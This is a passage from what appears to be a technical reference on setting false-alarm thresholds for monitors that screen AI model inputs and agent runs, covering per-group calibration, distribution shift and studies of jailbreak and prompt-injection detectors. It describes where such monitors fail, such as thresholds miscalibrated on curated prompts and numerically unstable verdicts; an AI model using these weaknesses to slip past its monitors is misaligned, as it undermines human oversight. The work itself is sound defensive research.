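Separate thresholds avoid this but need more examples. Forty examples split evenly among eight groups leave five per group, too few to set any threshold at a 5% false-positive rate. If the forty are pooled, the threshold is the second-highest score. With ten groups, keeping each group's false-positive rate to 5% on average takes 190 examples in total. By the minimum-sample formula given earlier, 95% confidence that a given group's threshold meets the 5% limit takes 59 examples per group, or 590 in total. For 95% confidence that all ten thresholds meet it at once, the operator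 can divide the 5% chance of failure by ten, which raises the requirement to 104 per group, or 1,040 in total.

*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) gives a practical example of the problem with a shared threshold. The detectors screen web posts for machine-written text, so human posts are the benign items. The researchers set one threshold for eight sections of text, including news, recipes and reviews, using 3,000 human documents and a false-alarm budget of 0.1%. They then tested each section on separate human documents and required the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate to be at most 1%. Two detectors, DeBERTa-v3 and a version of Binoculars that first cleans the text, each flagged seven of the 7,521 human documents. The Binoculars version passed, with a bound of 0.91% in its worst section, but DeBERTa-v3 failed with 1.20%. Ten of the seventeen existing detectors failed in the main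 comparison.

Some of those failures are based on very little evidence. The detector RADAR flagged only two human-written documents in total. Its bound of 1.20% is possible only if both were among the 521 reviews, the smallest section. RADAR would have passed if the same two flags had come from a section of 1,000 documents. An operator who wants to check every group therefore needs enough extra benign examples from each one.

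### What a 5% false-alarm rate can promise

A guarantee on the mixture's false positive rate applies to all benign traffic taken together. The rank rule can provide this guarantee with as few as 19 pooled examples, provided the operator draws them in the proportions of live traffic. The guarantee no longer holds if those proportions change. For example, if programmers grow from half of the traffic to 80%, the shared threshold of 2.34 flags 7.4% of benign items, even though neither group has changed its behaviour.

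A guarantee on the false-alarm rate within each known group holds whatever the mix of traffic, and it keeps programmers from getting most of the false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each group meets this guarantee exactly, on average over reference sets, if every group has at least 19 examples.

To guarantee a false-alarm rate for a new group, meaning a tool, customer or task with no examples in the reference set, the operator has to treat the known groups and the new one as draws from the same wider population. The guaranteed rate is an average over the groups that could be drawn, so the rate for a particular new group can be much higher.

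Much of the difficulty in reading this literature comes from methods that improve one of these rates and offer a guarantee for another.

### Standardising scores within each group

If groups differ mainly in the level and spread of their scores, the operator can remove those differences before pooling. For each group, the operator finds a typical score, such as the median, and a measure of spread, such as the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). The operator subtracts the typical score from every reference and live score in that group and divides the result by the spread, then pools the converted reference scores and applies the rank rule once. In the example with chat users and programmers, subtracting each group's mean gives both groups the same distribution, and a single threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of each.

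Standardising scores does not give the groups' distributions the same shape. Suppose one group's scores are normal and the other's are exponential, and the operator converts both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A shared threshold set to flag 5% of the pooled scores then flags 3.8% of the normal group and 6.2% of the exponential group, a difference most operators could accept. If the operator lowers the target to 0.1%, nearly all the false alarms come from the exponential group, 0.2% of which is flagged.

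A less obvious error occurs when the operator uses the same few examples both to estimate each group's typical score and as references. Each reference lies closer to its group's estimated mean than a live item does, because it helped to determine that mean. If there are many groups with five examples each, and scores are normally distributed with a known spread, subtracting the group mean leaves references with 0.8 times the true variance and live items with 1.2 times. A threshold meant to flag 5% of benign items then flags 9.0% of live ones, or 5.9% with twenty examples per group. In groups of five, centring each reference on the mean of the other four lowers the rate to 4.7%. The operator could also reserve some examples for estimating the mean alone.

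Standardising therefore has no finite-sample guarantee for a known group, but it can still remove a large error. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) reports an example from a monitor for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads. The monitor measured how far a model's responses departed from a statistical baseline. With one baseline for all responses, it had an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out data, but its false-alarm rate reached 92% on inputs as varied as realistic ones. Yin then compared each response only with the baseline for its own prompt. The false-alarm rate fell to 30%, and the monitor still detected every strong attack.

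A rate of 30% is still six times a 5% budget. Yin reached the final design after five rounds of changes on a single family of models, so the size of the improvement may not carry over. The comparison also requires a baseline for every probe, which suits a fixed set of test prompts better than whatever users type. The comparison does show how badly a single baseline can fail when the inputs differ, even for a detector that ranks fairly well.

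### Clustering similar groups

An operator with many small groups can cluster those with similar benign scores, then set one threshold for each cluster by applying the rank rule within it. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) develops this method for classifiers with many categories and few examples of each. In monitoring, groups take the place of categories. Groups the operator cannot match to others go into a "null" cluster and use the threshold from the full pool.

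Suppose eight tools have twenty benign examples each. The operator uses ten examples from each tool to group the tools into two clusters of four. The other ten from each tool serve as references, so each cluster has forty, which puts its threshold at the second-highest reference score.

The method guarantees the average false-alarm rate within each cluster. It guarantees the rate for a single group only if all groups in each cluster have identical score distributions, and ten examples per group are too few to judge that reliably. If two tools' average scores differ by one standard deviation, the difference between their sample means has a standard error of 0.45, so the operator will sometimes put them in the same cluster by mistake. If a cluster contains three tools with an average score of 0 and one with an average of 1, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate across the cluster is about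 2.07. That threshold flags 1.9% of benign items from each of the first three tools and 14% from the fourth.

The operator can instead cluster by a category known in advance, such as file tools or mail tools, which leaves every benign score free for setting thresholds. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compared clusters based on score distributions with clusters taken from a known hierarchy of categories. It concludes that score distributions are the better basis for conformal prediction, while a hierarchy gives more insight into the underlying process. With a few dozen examples, saving data is probably the stronger reason to use a hierarchy.

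### Shrinking a group's threshold towards the pooled one

Clustering either merges two groups or keeps them apart. Shrinkage gives each group its own threshold but moves it part of the way towards the pooled one, and moves it further when the group has less data. The idea comes from small-area estimation, in which statisticians improve an estimate for a district with few survey responses by borrowing from other districts. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) traces that work to Fay and Herriot in 1979. The threshold for group g is

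w × (own threshold) + (1 − w) × (pooled threshold), where w = τ² / (τ² + v).

Here v is the variance of the group's own threshold across reference sets, and τ² is the variance of the groups' true thresholds around the pooled one. The value of w is close to 0 when the group's own threshold is unreliable (large v) and close to 1 when the groups' true thresholds differ widely (large τ²).

In the example of chat users and programmers, each group has twenty references, and the operator knows the pooled threshold of 2.34 accurately from a large log. The rank rule sets each group's own threshold at its highest score, which has a variance of 0.276 for twenty normal scores with a standard deviation of 1. The true thresholds, 1.645 and 2.645, are each 0.5 from their average, so we take τ² as 0.25. (The formula ignores that the pooled threshold is slightly above that average.) The weight on a group's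 own threshold is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.276), or 0.48. If the programmers' highest score is 2.87, their threshold becomes 0.48 × 2.87 + 0.52 × 2.34 = 2.59.

Averaged over all possible reference sets, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Threshold | Chat users, average rate | Programmers, average rate | Chat users, rate exceeded for one set in twenty | Programmers, rate exceeded for one set in twenty |
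|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.0% | 9.0% | – | – |
| Separate | 4.8% | 4.8% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Shrunk | 2.0% | 6.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |

Shrinkage makes large overshoots rarer in both groups, but the false-positive rate for programmers now exceeds the budget on average. With 200 references per group, the weight on each group's own threshold would rise to about 0.92, and the pooled threshold would have little effect.

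The method looks better in the example than it would in practice because the example supplies v and τ². An operator must estimate v from the same twenty scores, perhaps with a bootstrap, and τ² from the spread of thresholds across groups, which takes more than two groups. Shrinkage does the most harm to a group unlike all the others, since it pulls that group's threshold towards an unrelated value. A shrunk threshold has no guarantee for the mixture, a known group or a new group.

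Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, show how to use data from other groups while keeping the guarantee for a known group. They apply shrinkage to the score instead of the threshold. For example, the score might measure an item's distance from a centre estimated partly from other groups' data. The operator then ranks the new item only against references from its own group. The guarantee still holds because the rank rule is valid for any score that treats those references and the new item alike. A better centre can make the score more informative, but the group still needs 19 references of its own for a 5% budget.

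### Adding synthetic references

An operator could also ask a language model to write a thousand ordinary prompts and use their scores as references. If these prompts are tidier than real ones, their scores will be too low, and a threshold based on them will flag too many real users. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) uses synthetic scores in a way that limits the effect of such a mismatch.

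Suppose the operator has a 5% budget, a large synthetic set and only ten real references, too few for the rank rule. The synthetic method works in four steps:

1. Find the live item's rank among the eleven real scores, counting its own.
2. Look up the window for that rank, which is the range of synthetic scores where a real score of that rank would probably fall if the two distributions matched.
3. Replace the live score with the nearest synthetic score inside the window.
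4. Apply the rank rule to that replacement, using the synthetic set as references.

An item that outscores all ten real references can land almost anywhere in the top quarter of the synthetic scores, so the synthetic data determine whether the monitor flags it. An item that ranks near the middle of the references cannot land near the top, however low the synthetic scores are. If each window's upper end excludes a 5% chance, only the windows for the two highest ranks reach the top 5% of the synthetic set, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most 2/11, or 18.2%, even if the synthetic data are worthless. If the synthetic data match real traffic, the rate is close to 5%.

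The operator gets a working threshold from ten examples, but with a weak guarantee instead of the usual one. The windows also do not protect against synthetic scores that are much too high. Such scores may cause the monitor to flag nothing, which satisfies any limit on false alarms but makes the monitor useless.

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends the approach to hypothesis tests, including multiple tests at once, and allows any auxiliary data in place of synthetic data. Benign scores from other groups qualify, so the method can provide a form of partial pooling for a known group. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes the method's protective part as a guardrail against relying too heavily on poor synthetic data. Unlike most compromises that set a threshold with fewer than 19 examples from the group, this method limits the group's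 false-alarm rate without assuming that the groups resemble one another.

### A threshold for a group nobody has seen

When a company connects a new tool, the monitor has to score the tool's first call before any benign example of its use exists, so the operator has only examples from older groups. The number of those groups then matters more than the number of examples in each, because extra examples from old groups reveal little about where a new one will lie. Correlated steps from a few tasks, discussed earlier, pose the same problem.

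Dunn and colleagues model this with two stages of random sampling. Nature first draws a distribution for each group, then draws that group's examples from it. Their simplest valid method is the earlier remedy for correlated steps, which keeps one random example from each group. The remaining scores and the first score from a new group are then exchangeable, and the rank rule applies with the number of groups in place of n. A 5% budget needs 19 groups. (Dunn and colleagues state their results for ranges with a lower and an upper limit, which need about twice as many groups. A monitor needs only the upper limit.)

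Discarding most of the data makes the threshold depend on which examples the operator happened to keep. Dunn and colleagues therefore repeat the draw many times and average the resulting p-values. This doubles the proven limit on the false-alarm rate, to 10% for a 5% budget, but they report a rate close to 5% in practice. Another of their methods, CDF pooling, uses every example. It averages the groups' score distributions, weighting each group equally, and takes the quantile of the average. It works with any number of groups, but its false-alarm rate approaches the budget only as the number of groups grows.

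*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) adds the correction that CDF pooling lacks. With K known groups, each group gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its examples. The remaining 1/(K + 1) represents the new group and is assigned to a placeholder score of infinity. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of these weighted scores.

The proof resembles the one for the ordinary rank rule. Lee and colleagues assume hierarchical exchangeability: reordering the groups, or the examples within any group, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. If the new group had a full set of examples, including the live item, and all of them were on the list, the live item could be treated as a random member of a randomly chosen group. It would then exceed the list's 1 − α quantile with probability at most α. Because the operator cannot see the new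 group's scores, the rule moves their weight to infinity, which can only raise the threshold. The expected false-alarm rate is therefore at most α. If no scores tie, it is also at least α − 2/(K + 1).

With 39 groups of ten examples and a 5% budget, each example has a weight of 1/400 and the imaginary score has a weight of 1/40, which is half the budget. The other half covers the ten highest-scoring examples, so the threshold is the 11th-highest of the 390 scores. The ordinary rank rule, which treats all 390 scores as exchangeable, would pick the 19th-highest. With 19 groups, the imaginary score uses the whole budget, so the threshold is the highest score. With 18 groups, there is no threshold. Both results hold however many examples each group has.

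This guarantee holds only on average across new groups. In the population that Dunn and colleagues simulated, group means are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores are normally distributed around their group's mean with the same standard deviation. The ideal threshold, which flags 5% of benign items across new groups, is 2.33. It flags 1.0% of benign items in a group with a mean of 0, 9% in a group with a mean of 1 and 37% in a group with a mean of 2. In about a quarter of new groups, it flags more than 5% of benign items.

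Lee and colleagues offer a stricter version of the guarantee for repeated measurements, such as many runs of the same task. It controls the average of the squared error rate across cases, which penalises uneven rates. If every task has a 5% false-alarm rate, the average square is 0.0025. If one task in twenty has a 100% rate and the others have none, the average rate is still 5%, but the average square is 0.05, twenty times higher. In their simulations, the stricter guarantee kept error rates low for nearly all cases. It raised the threshold only slightly when the underlying model was accurate, and considerably more when the model fitted poorly.

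All of these methods assume that the new group is drawn from the same population as the old ones. This assumption can fail because companies do not choose tools at random. If a firm has monitored nineteen office tools and then connects one that executes code, it has little reason to expect the new tool to be exchangeable with the others, and more data from the office tools would not change that.

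### Learning from auxiliary tasks

A new group often comes with a few benign examples from testing. In *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021) use older tasks to learn how to interpret so few examples. They treat the older tasks and the new one as exchangeable, and report much tighter predictions in language, vision and drug discovery than conformal prediction achieves from the few examples alone.

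A simple version for a monitor needs no learning. In each old group, the operator sets aside five benign examples, subtracts their mean score from the group's other scores, and adds the adjusted scores to Lee and colleagues' weighted list. When a new group arrives, the operator subtracts the mean score of its own five benign examples from every live score. Because the operator adjusts old and new groups the same way, the guarantee for a new group still holds, and a 5% budget still requires 19 old groups.

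In Dunn and colleagues' simulated population, the adjustment sets the threshold 1.80 points above the mean of the five examples. Every group then has a false-alarm rate of 5%, averaged over the choice of those five, whereas a group with a mean of 2 had a rate of 37% without the adjustment. Fisch and colleagues' approach also learns from the older tasks how best to use the few examples.

The guarantee is still only an average over tasks, and an unlucky set of five examples can give a poor threshold. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* notes that Dobriban and Yu (2025) cover the similar case of predicting further items from a partly observed group.

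### How many categories a certified threshold takes

In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) studied what it takes to guarantee a false-alarm rate for a new group with 95% confidence instead of on average. They used photographs of industrial products, not language models, but the counting argument applies to any monitor that must handle new groups. Each group was a product category, such as bottles or cables. They used 15 categories from the MVTec benchmark, 12 from VisA and six kinds of metal part from MPDD. For each target category, the detector saw between one and eight photographs of normal products, then scored each new photograph by how poorly a simple model of the normal ones could reconstruct its features.

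Thai and Nguyen first set thresholds from the target category alone. With four normal photographs the resolution floor is 20%, so budgets of 1%, 5% and 10% produced no alarms. At a budget of 20%, they tested the detector on photographs altered by noise, blur, changes in brightness or JPEG compression, while the four reference photographs stayed clean. With added noise, the false-alarm rate on MVTec was 34.1%, the highest in the study, but it varied widely between categories, and the middle half ranged from 17% to 48%. The MVTec rate was 33.6% with compression and about 22% with the milder changes. On VisA, the rate stayed between 13% and 15%.

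The next method used data from other categories to set the threshold. It standardised each category's scores using the median and median absolute deviation of its few normal photographs, then divided the other categories into three sets. About half served as references for ranking scores, a quarter supplied candidate thresholds, and the last quarter tested those candidates. A candidate passed only if an upper confidence bound on the average false-alarm rate across the test categories was within the false-alarm budget. If none passed, the monitor raised no alarms.

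The number of test categories limits how low a false-alarm rate this procedure can certify. Suppose a candidate threshold causes no false alarms in any of n categories. In the worst case consistent with that result, the threshold flags every normal item in a few of the population's categories and none in the rest. The minimum-sample formula given earlier then applies, with categories in place of examples. For 95% confidence, Thai and Nguyen therefore need at least 14 categories for a 20% false-alarm budget, 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%.

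Those minimums apply to any method that relies only on independent category results and assumes nothing about their distribution. Thai and Nguyen's procedure divides its allowance for error among several budgets and candidates and uses Hoeffding's bound, which is cruder, so it needs at least 60, 240 and 958 categories for the same three budgets. It had three or four.

Thai and Nguyen ran 960 configurations, combining four pairs of source and target datasets, four ways of selecting source images, four numbers of normal photographs, three budgets and five image conditions. None produced a usable threshold. The lowest upper bound for any candidate was 95%, while the largest budget was 20%. This result was certain in advance because every configuration had too few categories, and Thai and Nguyen note that the 960 failures are therefore not independent. A different split would not have helped,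 since at most 13 categories could have been used for testing. The runs confirm that the procedure returns no threshold when there are too few categories, but the evidence for the minimum number of categories is the proof.

Thai and Nguyen got a much larger sample from the same archive by counting images instead of categories. Each case had between 72 and 191 test images, and the procedure found a usable threshold in 36.7% to 60.3% of cases, depending on the datasets. The guarantee for those thresholds covers further images from the same mixture of categories, but not images from a new category, and it holds only if the images are independent. The same limits apply to an operator who has thousands of benign prompts from four customers, so a threshold set this way would have no guarantee for a fifth customer.

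Thai and Nguyen also tested plain pooling, with standardised scores from all of the other categories and no certification. These are its average false-alarm rates:

| Reference categories → target | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec → MVTec | 7.5% | 13.1% | 24.2% |
| VisA → VisA | 6.0% | 11.1% | 20.8% |
| MVTec → VisA | 2.8% | 4.8% | 9.9% |
| MVTec → MPDD | 3.0% | 6.6% | 15.7% |

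Within a dataset, the false-alarm rates are somewhat above the budget, as expected, because plain pooling makes no allowance for the unseen category. Across datasets, they fall well below it, so the monitor misses more defects. At a 5% budget, it caught 40% of defects within MVTec but only 17% in VisA when it used MVTec references. Pooling was roughly right on average even where certification was impossible, but the averages don't show how individual categories fared.

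The choice between 95% confidence and control on average matters even more for groups than for examples, because groups are harder to collect. Lee and colleagues' rule needs four groups for a 20% budget, nine for 10% and 19 for 5%. If the categories in a benchmark count as exchangeable draws, the 11 to 15 available to Thai and Nguyen would have been enough to meet a 10% budget on average, but not a 5% one.

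### How few trusted runs a score needs

Some results on AI agents seem to show that a few benign runs are enough. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that stop before finishing a task and report no error. The agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. The detector compares a model's activations at each step with their average over trusted, successful runs, and a run's score is its largest standardised distance from that average.

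Naagarajan and Streif had 21 successful runs of one agent and repeated the test with random subsets of them. The AUROC was 0.842 with all 21, between 0.81 and 0.84 with as few as five, and 0.803 with three. The 0.842 is somewhat optimistic because they scored the successful runs against an average that included those same runs. Scoring each successful run against the others gave 0.781. On arithmetic problems, where successes were more common, the AUROC rose only from 0.678 with three runs to 0.702 with fifty.

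These figures measure ranking, and the trusted runs in the sweep serve as scoring examples. A few runs can be enough to estimate the centre of normal behaviour and rank other runs by their distance from it. But a threshold depends on how far the most unusual benign run lies from that centre, and a few runs give little information about that.

Of the 21 successful runs, 16 came from the airline domain and five from the shop domain. When each domain was tested separately with all of its own successes, the activation score had an AUROC of about 0.82 for the airline and 0.72 for the shop. Naagarajan and Streif warn that a reference does not transfer cleanly between domains and advise calibrating each deployment separately. But on a larger set of runs, they found that detectors transferred between the two domains nearly as well as they worked within each, and they attribute the earlier transfer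 failure to the small number of successful shop runs.

With a 10% false-alarm budget, the rank rule on all 21 runs sets the threshold at the second-highest score, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 9.1% if live traffic has the same mix of domains. The 16 airline runs alone put the threshold at their highest score, with an expected rate of 5.9%. The five shop runs cannot give an expected rate below 16.7%, so they are too few to set their own threshold within the budget, even though five runs were enough to rank failures above successes fairly well.

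## When the reference set does not match live benign data

Suppose an operator uses the 21 agent runs from the airline and the shop to set a threshold. If the shop's share of live requests then grows, or customers start asking for something new, the benign scores change while the threshold stays the same. A difference between the distributions of reference scores and live benign scores is called a shift. A shift can raise or lower the false-alarm rate, and collecting more references from the same source does not remove it.

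### Where the rank proof fails

Most of the proof of the rank rule is arithmetic. In any list of n + 1 scores, at most n + 1 − k can lie above the kth lowest. Only the next step uses exchangeability, which makes the new benign item equally likely to be any entry in the list. If live benign items tend to score higher than the references, the new item ranks near the top more often than exchangeability implies, and the proof doesn't limit how much more often. In the extreme case, the monitor flags every live benign item because they all outscore every reference.

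To limit the error, we need a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. At a fixed threshold t, "the score is above t" is one such event, so

|live false-alarm rate − reference false-alarm rate| ≤ total variation distance.

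If the live item is independent of the references, this holds for every threshold a reference set might produce. Averaging over reference sets then gives an expected live rate of at most α plus the distance. Only the distance between the score distributions matters, not how different the inputs look. For example, prompts in two languages may have no words in common and still produce the same distribution of scores.

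In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) proved a bound that also covers scores that depend on one another or change over time. Take the list of n reference scores followed by the live score, and swap the live score with the ith reference score. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the original list and the swapped one. Under exchangeability, every dᵢ is zero.

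The swap leaves the kth lowest entry unchanged. The chance that the live score lies above that entry can therefore exceed the ith reference's chance by at most dᵢ. The chances for all n + 1 entries add up to at most n + 1 − k, so averaging over the entries gives

expected false-alarm rate ≤ α + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

For example, an operator with a 5% budget collects one benign reference a day for 39 days, while normally distributed scores rise by 0.01 standard deviations a day. A reference from j days ago has a dᵢ of about 0.0056j. The bound comes to 16%, but the true expected rate is about 7%. Older references add more to the bound, so Barber and colleagues also allow the operator to give older references less weight. This correction is for use after deployment.

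### Why the bounds say little at a 1% budget

Both bounds add a fixed amount to the budget, however small it is. A distance of 0.05 turns a 5% budget into a limit of 10%, which an operator might tolerate, but it turns a 1% budget into a limit of 6%. To guarantee a rate of at most 2% with a 1% budget, the operator would have to know that the distance is no more than 0.01. A few dozen scores can't show that, because two samples of forty from the same distribution typically differ by nearly 20 percentage points at some threshold by chance.

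The bounds are also loose in the tail, where thresholds lie. If benign scores are normal and live ones are half a standard deviation higher, the total variation distance is 0.197. The two distributions differ by that much at the point midway between their means, which 40% of reference scores and 60% of live scores exceed. At the thresholds an operator would use, the gap is much smaller:

| False-alarm budget | Threshold, in standard deviations | Live false-alarm rate | Limit from the simple bound |
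|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 12.6% | 24.7% |
| 1% | 2.326 | 3.4% | 20.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.5% | 19.8% |

Each live rate is the share of a standard normal distribution above the threshold minus 0.5. As the budget falls from 5% to 0.1%, the excess over the budget shrinks in percentage points, but the live rate rises from 2.5 to 4.8 times the budget. A review team staffed for the smaller budget would therefore be more overloaded. An equal shift in the other direction would lower the live rate from 5% to 1.6%, and the monitor would probably miss more harmful items.

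### How a shift changes the spread of false-alarm rates

Those figures assume a threshold that is exactly right for the reference distribution. A real threshold also varies with which reference examples the operator drew. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) shows how this sampling error combines with the error from the mismatch between reference and live data.

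Let F be the share of the reference distribution above the threshold. With independent references and no ties, F follows the beta law described earlier, whatever the live items look like. Now let g(u) be the share of live benign items above the level that a share u of the reference distribution exceeds. The live false-alarm rate is then g(F). In Ramos and colleagues' terms, the shift "transports" the beta law through the function g. For normal scores that rise by half a standard deviation,

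g(u) = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − u) − 0.5),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Because g increases with u, an operator can convert each percentile of the old law directly. Applied to reference sets from earlier in this reference, with a 5% budget, the formula gives:

| Reference scores and threshold | Chance that the live rate exceeds 5%: no shift | Same chance: half a standard deviation up | Rate exceeded for one set in twenty: no shift | Same rate: half a standard deviation up |
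|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, highest | 36% | 72% | 13.9% | 28% |
| 40, second highest | 40% | 87% | 11.3% | 24% |
| 59, highest | 5% | 39% | 5.0% | 13% |
| 999, 50th highest | 48% | nearly 100% | 6.2% | 15% |

The 59-example rule loses its 95% confidence but still does better than the others, because its threshold was stricter than the budget required. With 999 references, the threshold settles close to the wrong value, and the live rate is between about 10% and 15% for nine in ten reference sets.

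A wider spread of scores has a similar effect, even if the typical score stays the same. Ramos and colleagues give an example in which each score is the absolute value of a normally distributed error. If live errors are 10% larger than reference errors, a threshold meant to flag 10% of items flags about 13%. By the same formula, a threshold meant to flag 1% flags 1.9%. They also find that an increase in spread changes the average flag rate more than an equal decrease does, and that the effect hardly changes between 50 and 1,000 references.

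For shifts without a simple formula, they bound the error by the Wasserstein distance between the beta distribution and the distribution of the live false-alarm rate. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The average false-alarm rate can change by at most this distance. The bound on the chance of an unlucky threshold is much weaker. If the distance is one percentage point and the operator allows a margin of five points, it adds 20 percentage points to that chance. In either form, the operator has to know something about live scores that the reference set can't show, so the result is better suited to working out the consequences of a suspected shift than to guaranteeing a threshold.

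Correlation between references changes the beta law. Ramos and colleagues consider the extreme case in which all scores from the same source are identical. If forty references consist of ten from each of four tasks, the second-highest score is then also the highest of four independent scores. A threshold set there has an expected false-alarm rate of 20% on a new task, rather than the 4.9% expected if all forty scores were independent.

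### Why live benign scores differ

Trusted examples are often easier than live ones, because people can only vouch for examples they can check. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare a model's behaviour on new inputs with its behaviour on a trusted set. They note that the operator must trust both the outputs in that set and the process that produced them, and that such examples may be hard to obtain.

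Suppose 80% of live benign tasks are easy, with a mean score of 0, and 20% are hard, with a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the reference set contains only easy tasks, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm budget flags 26% of hard tasks and 9.2% of benign tasks overall. More than half of the false alarms are then on hard tasks. Thai and Nguyen's test of corrupted photographs against clean references is a similar case, and Gao's overshoot on AgentDojo shows that a shift can occur even in a planned test.

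Drift is a gradual shift. If scores rise by a tenth of a standard deviation each month, a threshold that initially flags 5% of benign items will flag 12.6% after five months and 33% after a year. Scores can also wander without any lasting change. In one of Ramos and colleagues' examples, each score depends partly on the one before, so high scores tend to follow high scores. Suppose 80% of a score's deviation from average carries over to the next score, and the threshold flags 5% of benign items in the long run. Just after a benign score 1.5 standard deviations above average, the next benign item has a 23% chance of a false alarm. Ten items after the high score, the chance is down to 7%. A reference set gathered in a single quiet or busy hour can therefore be misleading even when the long-run distribution stays the same.

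Model updates can change every score at once. A monitor that reads a model's activations has to be recalibrated for each new version of that model, because the same prompt produces different activations. Retraining the monitor can also change every score. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. In one version, all the safe training examples came from requests whose plain wording included alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. That version gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts a score near 1, so the threshold for a 1% budget had to rise to 0.9995.

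Some monitors give unstable verdicts even without retraining. Karne found that another classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, gave scores so close to 1 that its 1% threshold lay within a hundred-millionth of the maximum score. Numerical noise decided some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of requests changed verdict between runs. New hardware or a different numerical precision could plausibly change such a monitor's false-alarm rate.

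Operators can also create a shift by choosing references after seeing their scores. For example, an operator with 40 benign references and a 5% false-alarm budget might delete the two with the highest scores as suspected anomalies. The rank rule then sets the threshold at the highest of the remaining 38 scores, which was originally the third highest, and the expected false-alarm rate rises from 4.9% to 7.3%.

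A similar error builds up when an operator refreshes the reference set from items that the monitor passed. If the old threshold flagged 5% of benign items, the log of passed items lacks the top 5% of benign scores. A new threshold set to flag 5% of that log will flag 9.8% of all benign traffic, and a second refresh raises the figure to 14.3%. To avoid this, the operator has to put flagged items back into the log once reviewers have cleared them.

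### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors on four language models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), using references from a curated collection and live prompts from real users. Four of the detectors use the model's internals. MTK, described at the start, is based on neighbouring prompts. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients (how the model's parameters would change in response to it) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal states, and the linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those states. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable a language model finds each stretch of the text.

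For each of 20 pairs of detector and model, one study set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget using 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a set of curated instructions. It then applied the threshold to 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts. On further Dolly prompts, MTK's false-alarm rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, MTK's rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the budget. The linear probe, GradSafe and windowed perplexity also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did so on three.

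On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector–model pairs exceeded the false-alarm budget. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 reached 5.2%, only one false alarm over the budget of 25. Chance can explain larger overruns too, since Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that with 200 references, a well-matched threshold would keep the false-alarm rate below about 9% in 95% of cases. Most pairs were still above that level after a correction for the number of comparisons.

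Tehabsim and colleagues also checked two other explanations for the false alarms. The first was that some WildChat prompts labeled benign were really jailbreaks, so flagging them was correct. Removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed the results little, though less obvious attacks may remain because WildChat's benign labels are automatic. The second was that there were too few references. But when they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its false-alarm rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold. This suggests that the cause was the source of the references, although they ran this check on only one detector.

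Part of the mismatch comes from the scoring examples. MTK and the linear probe both use Dolly prompts to build their scores, so they give other Dolly prompts especially low anomaly scores, and the threshold comes out low. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the scoring prompts out of the reference set, but that does not help when both sets come from the same unrepresentative source. The scoring examples can't explain all of the mismatch, because windowed perplexity uses none and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat prompts.

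Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still imperfectly. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's thresholds with about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its false-alarm rate on separate ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%.

Resetting the thresholds also showed how much of the apparent detection had depended on excess false alarms. These are some of the results, with detection averaged over twelve families of jailbreak:

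| Detector and model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detected, Dolly threshold | Detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| GradSafe, Mistral | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| HiddenDetect, Vicuna | 9.8% | 77.2% | 52.9% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 2.6% | 3.7% | 9.4% |

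The last row shows the opposite pattern because the Dolly threshold was too high for that pair. In the other rows, the better detection rates come from a monitor that flags far more benign prompts than the operator agreed to. A published detection rate "at 5% false alarms" therefore tells readers little unless the benign prompts used to calculate the 5% resemble their own traffic.

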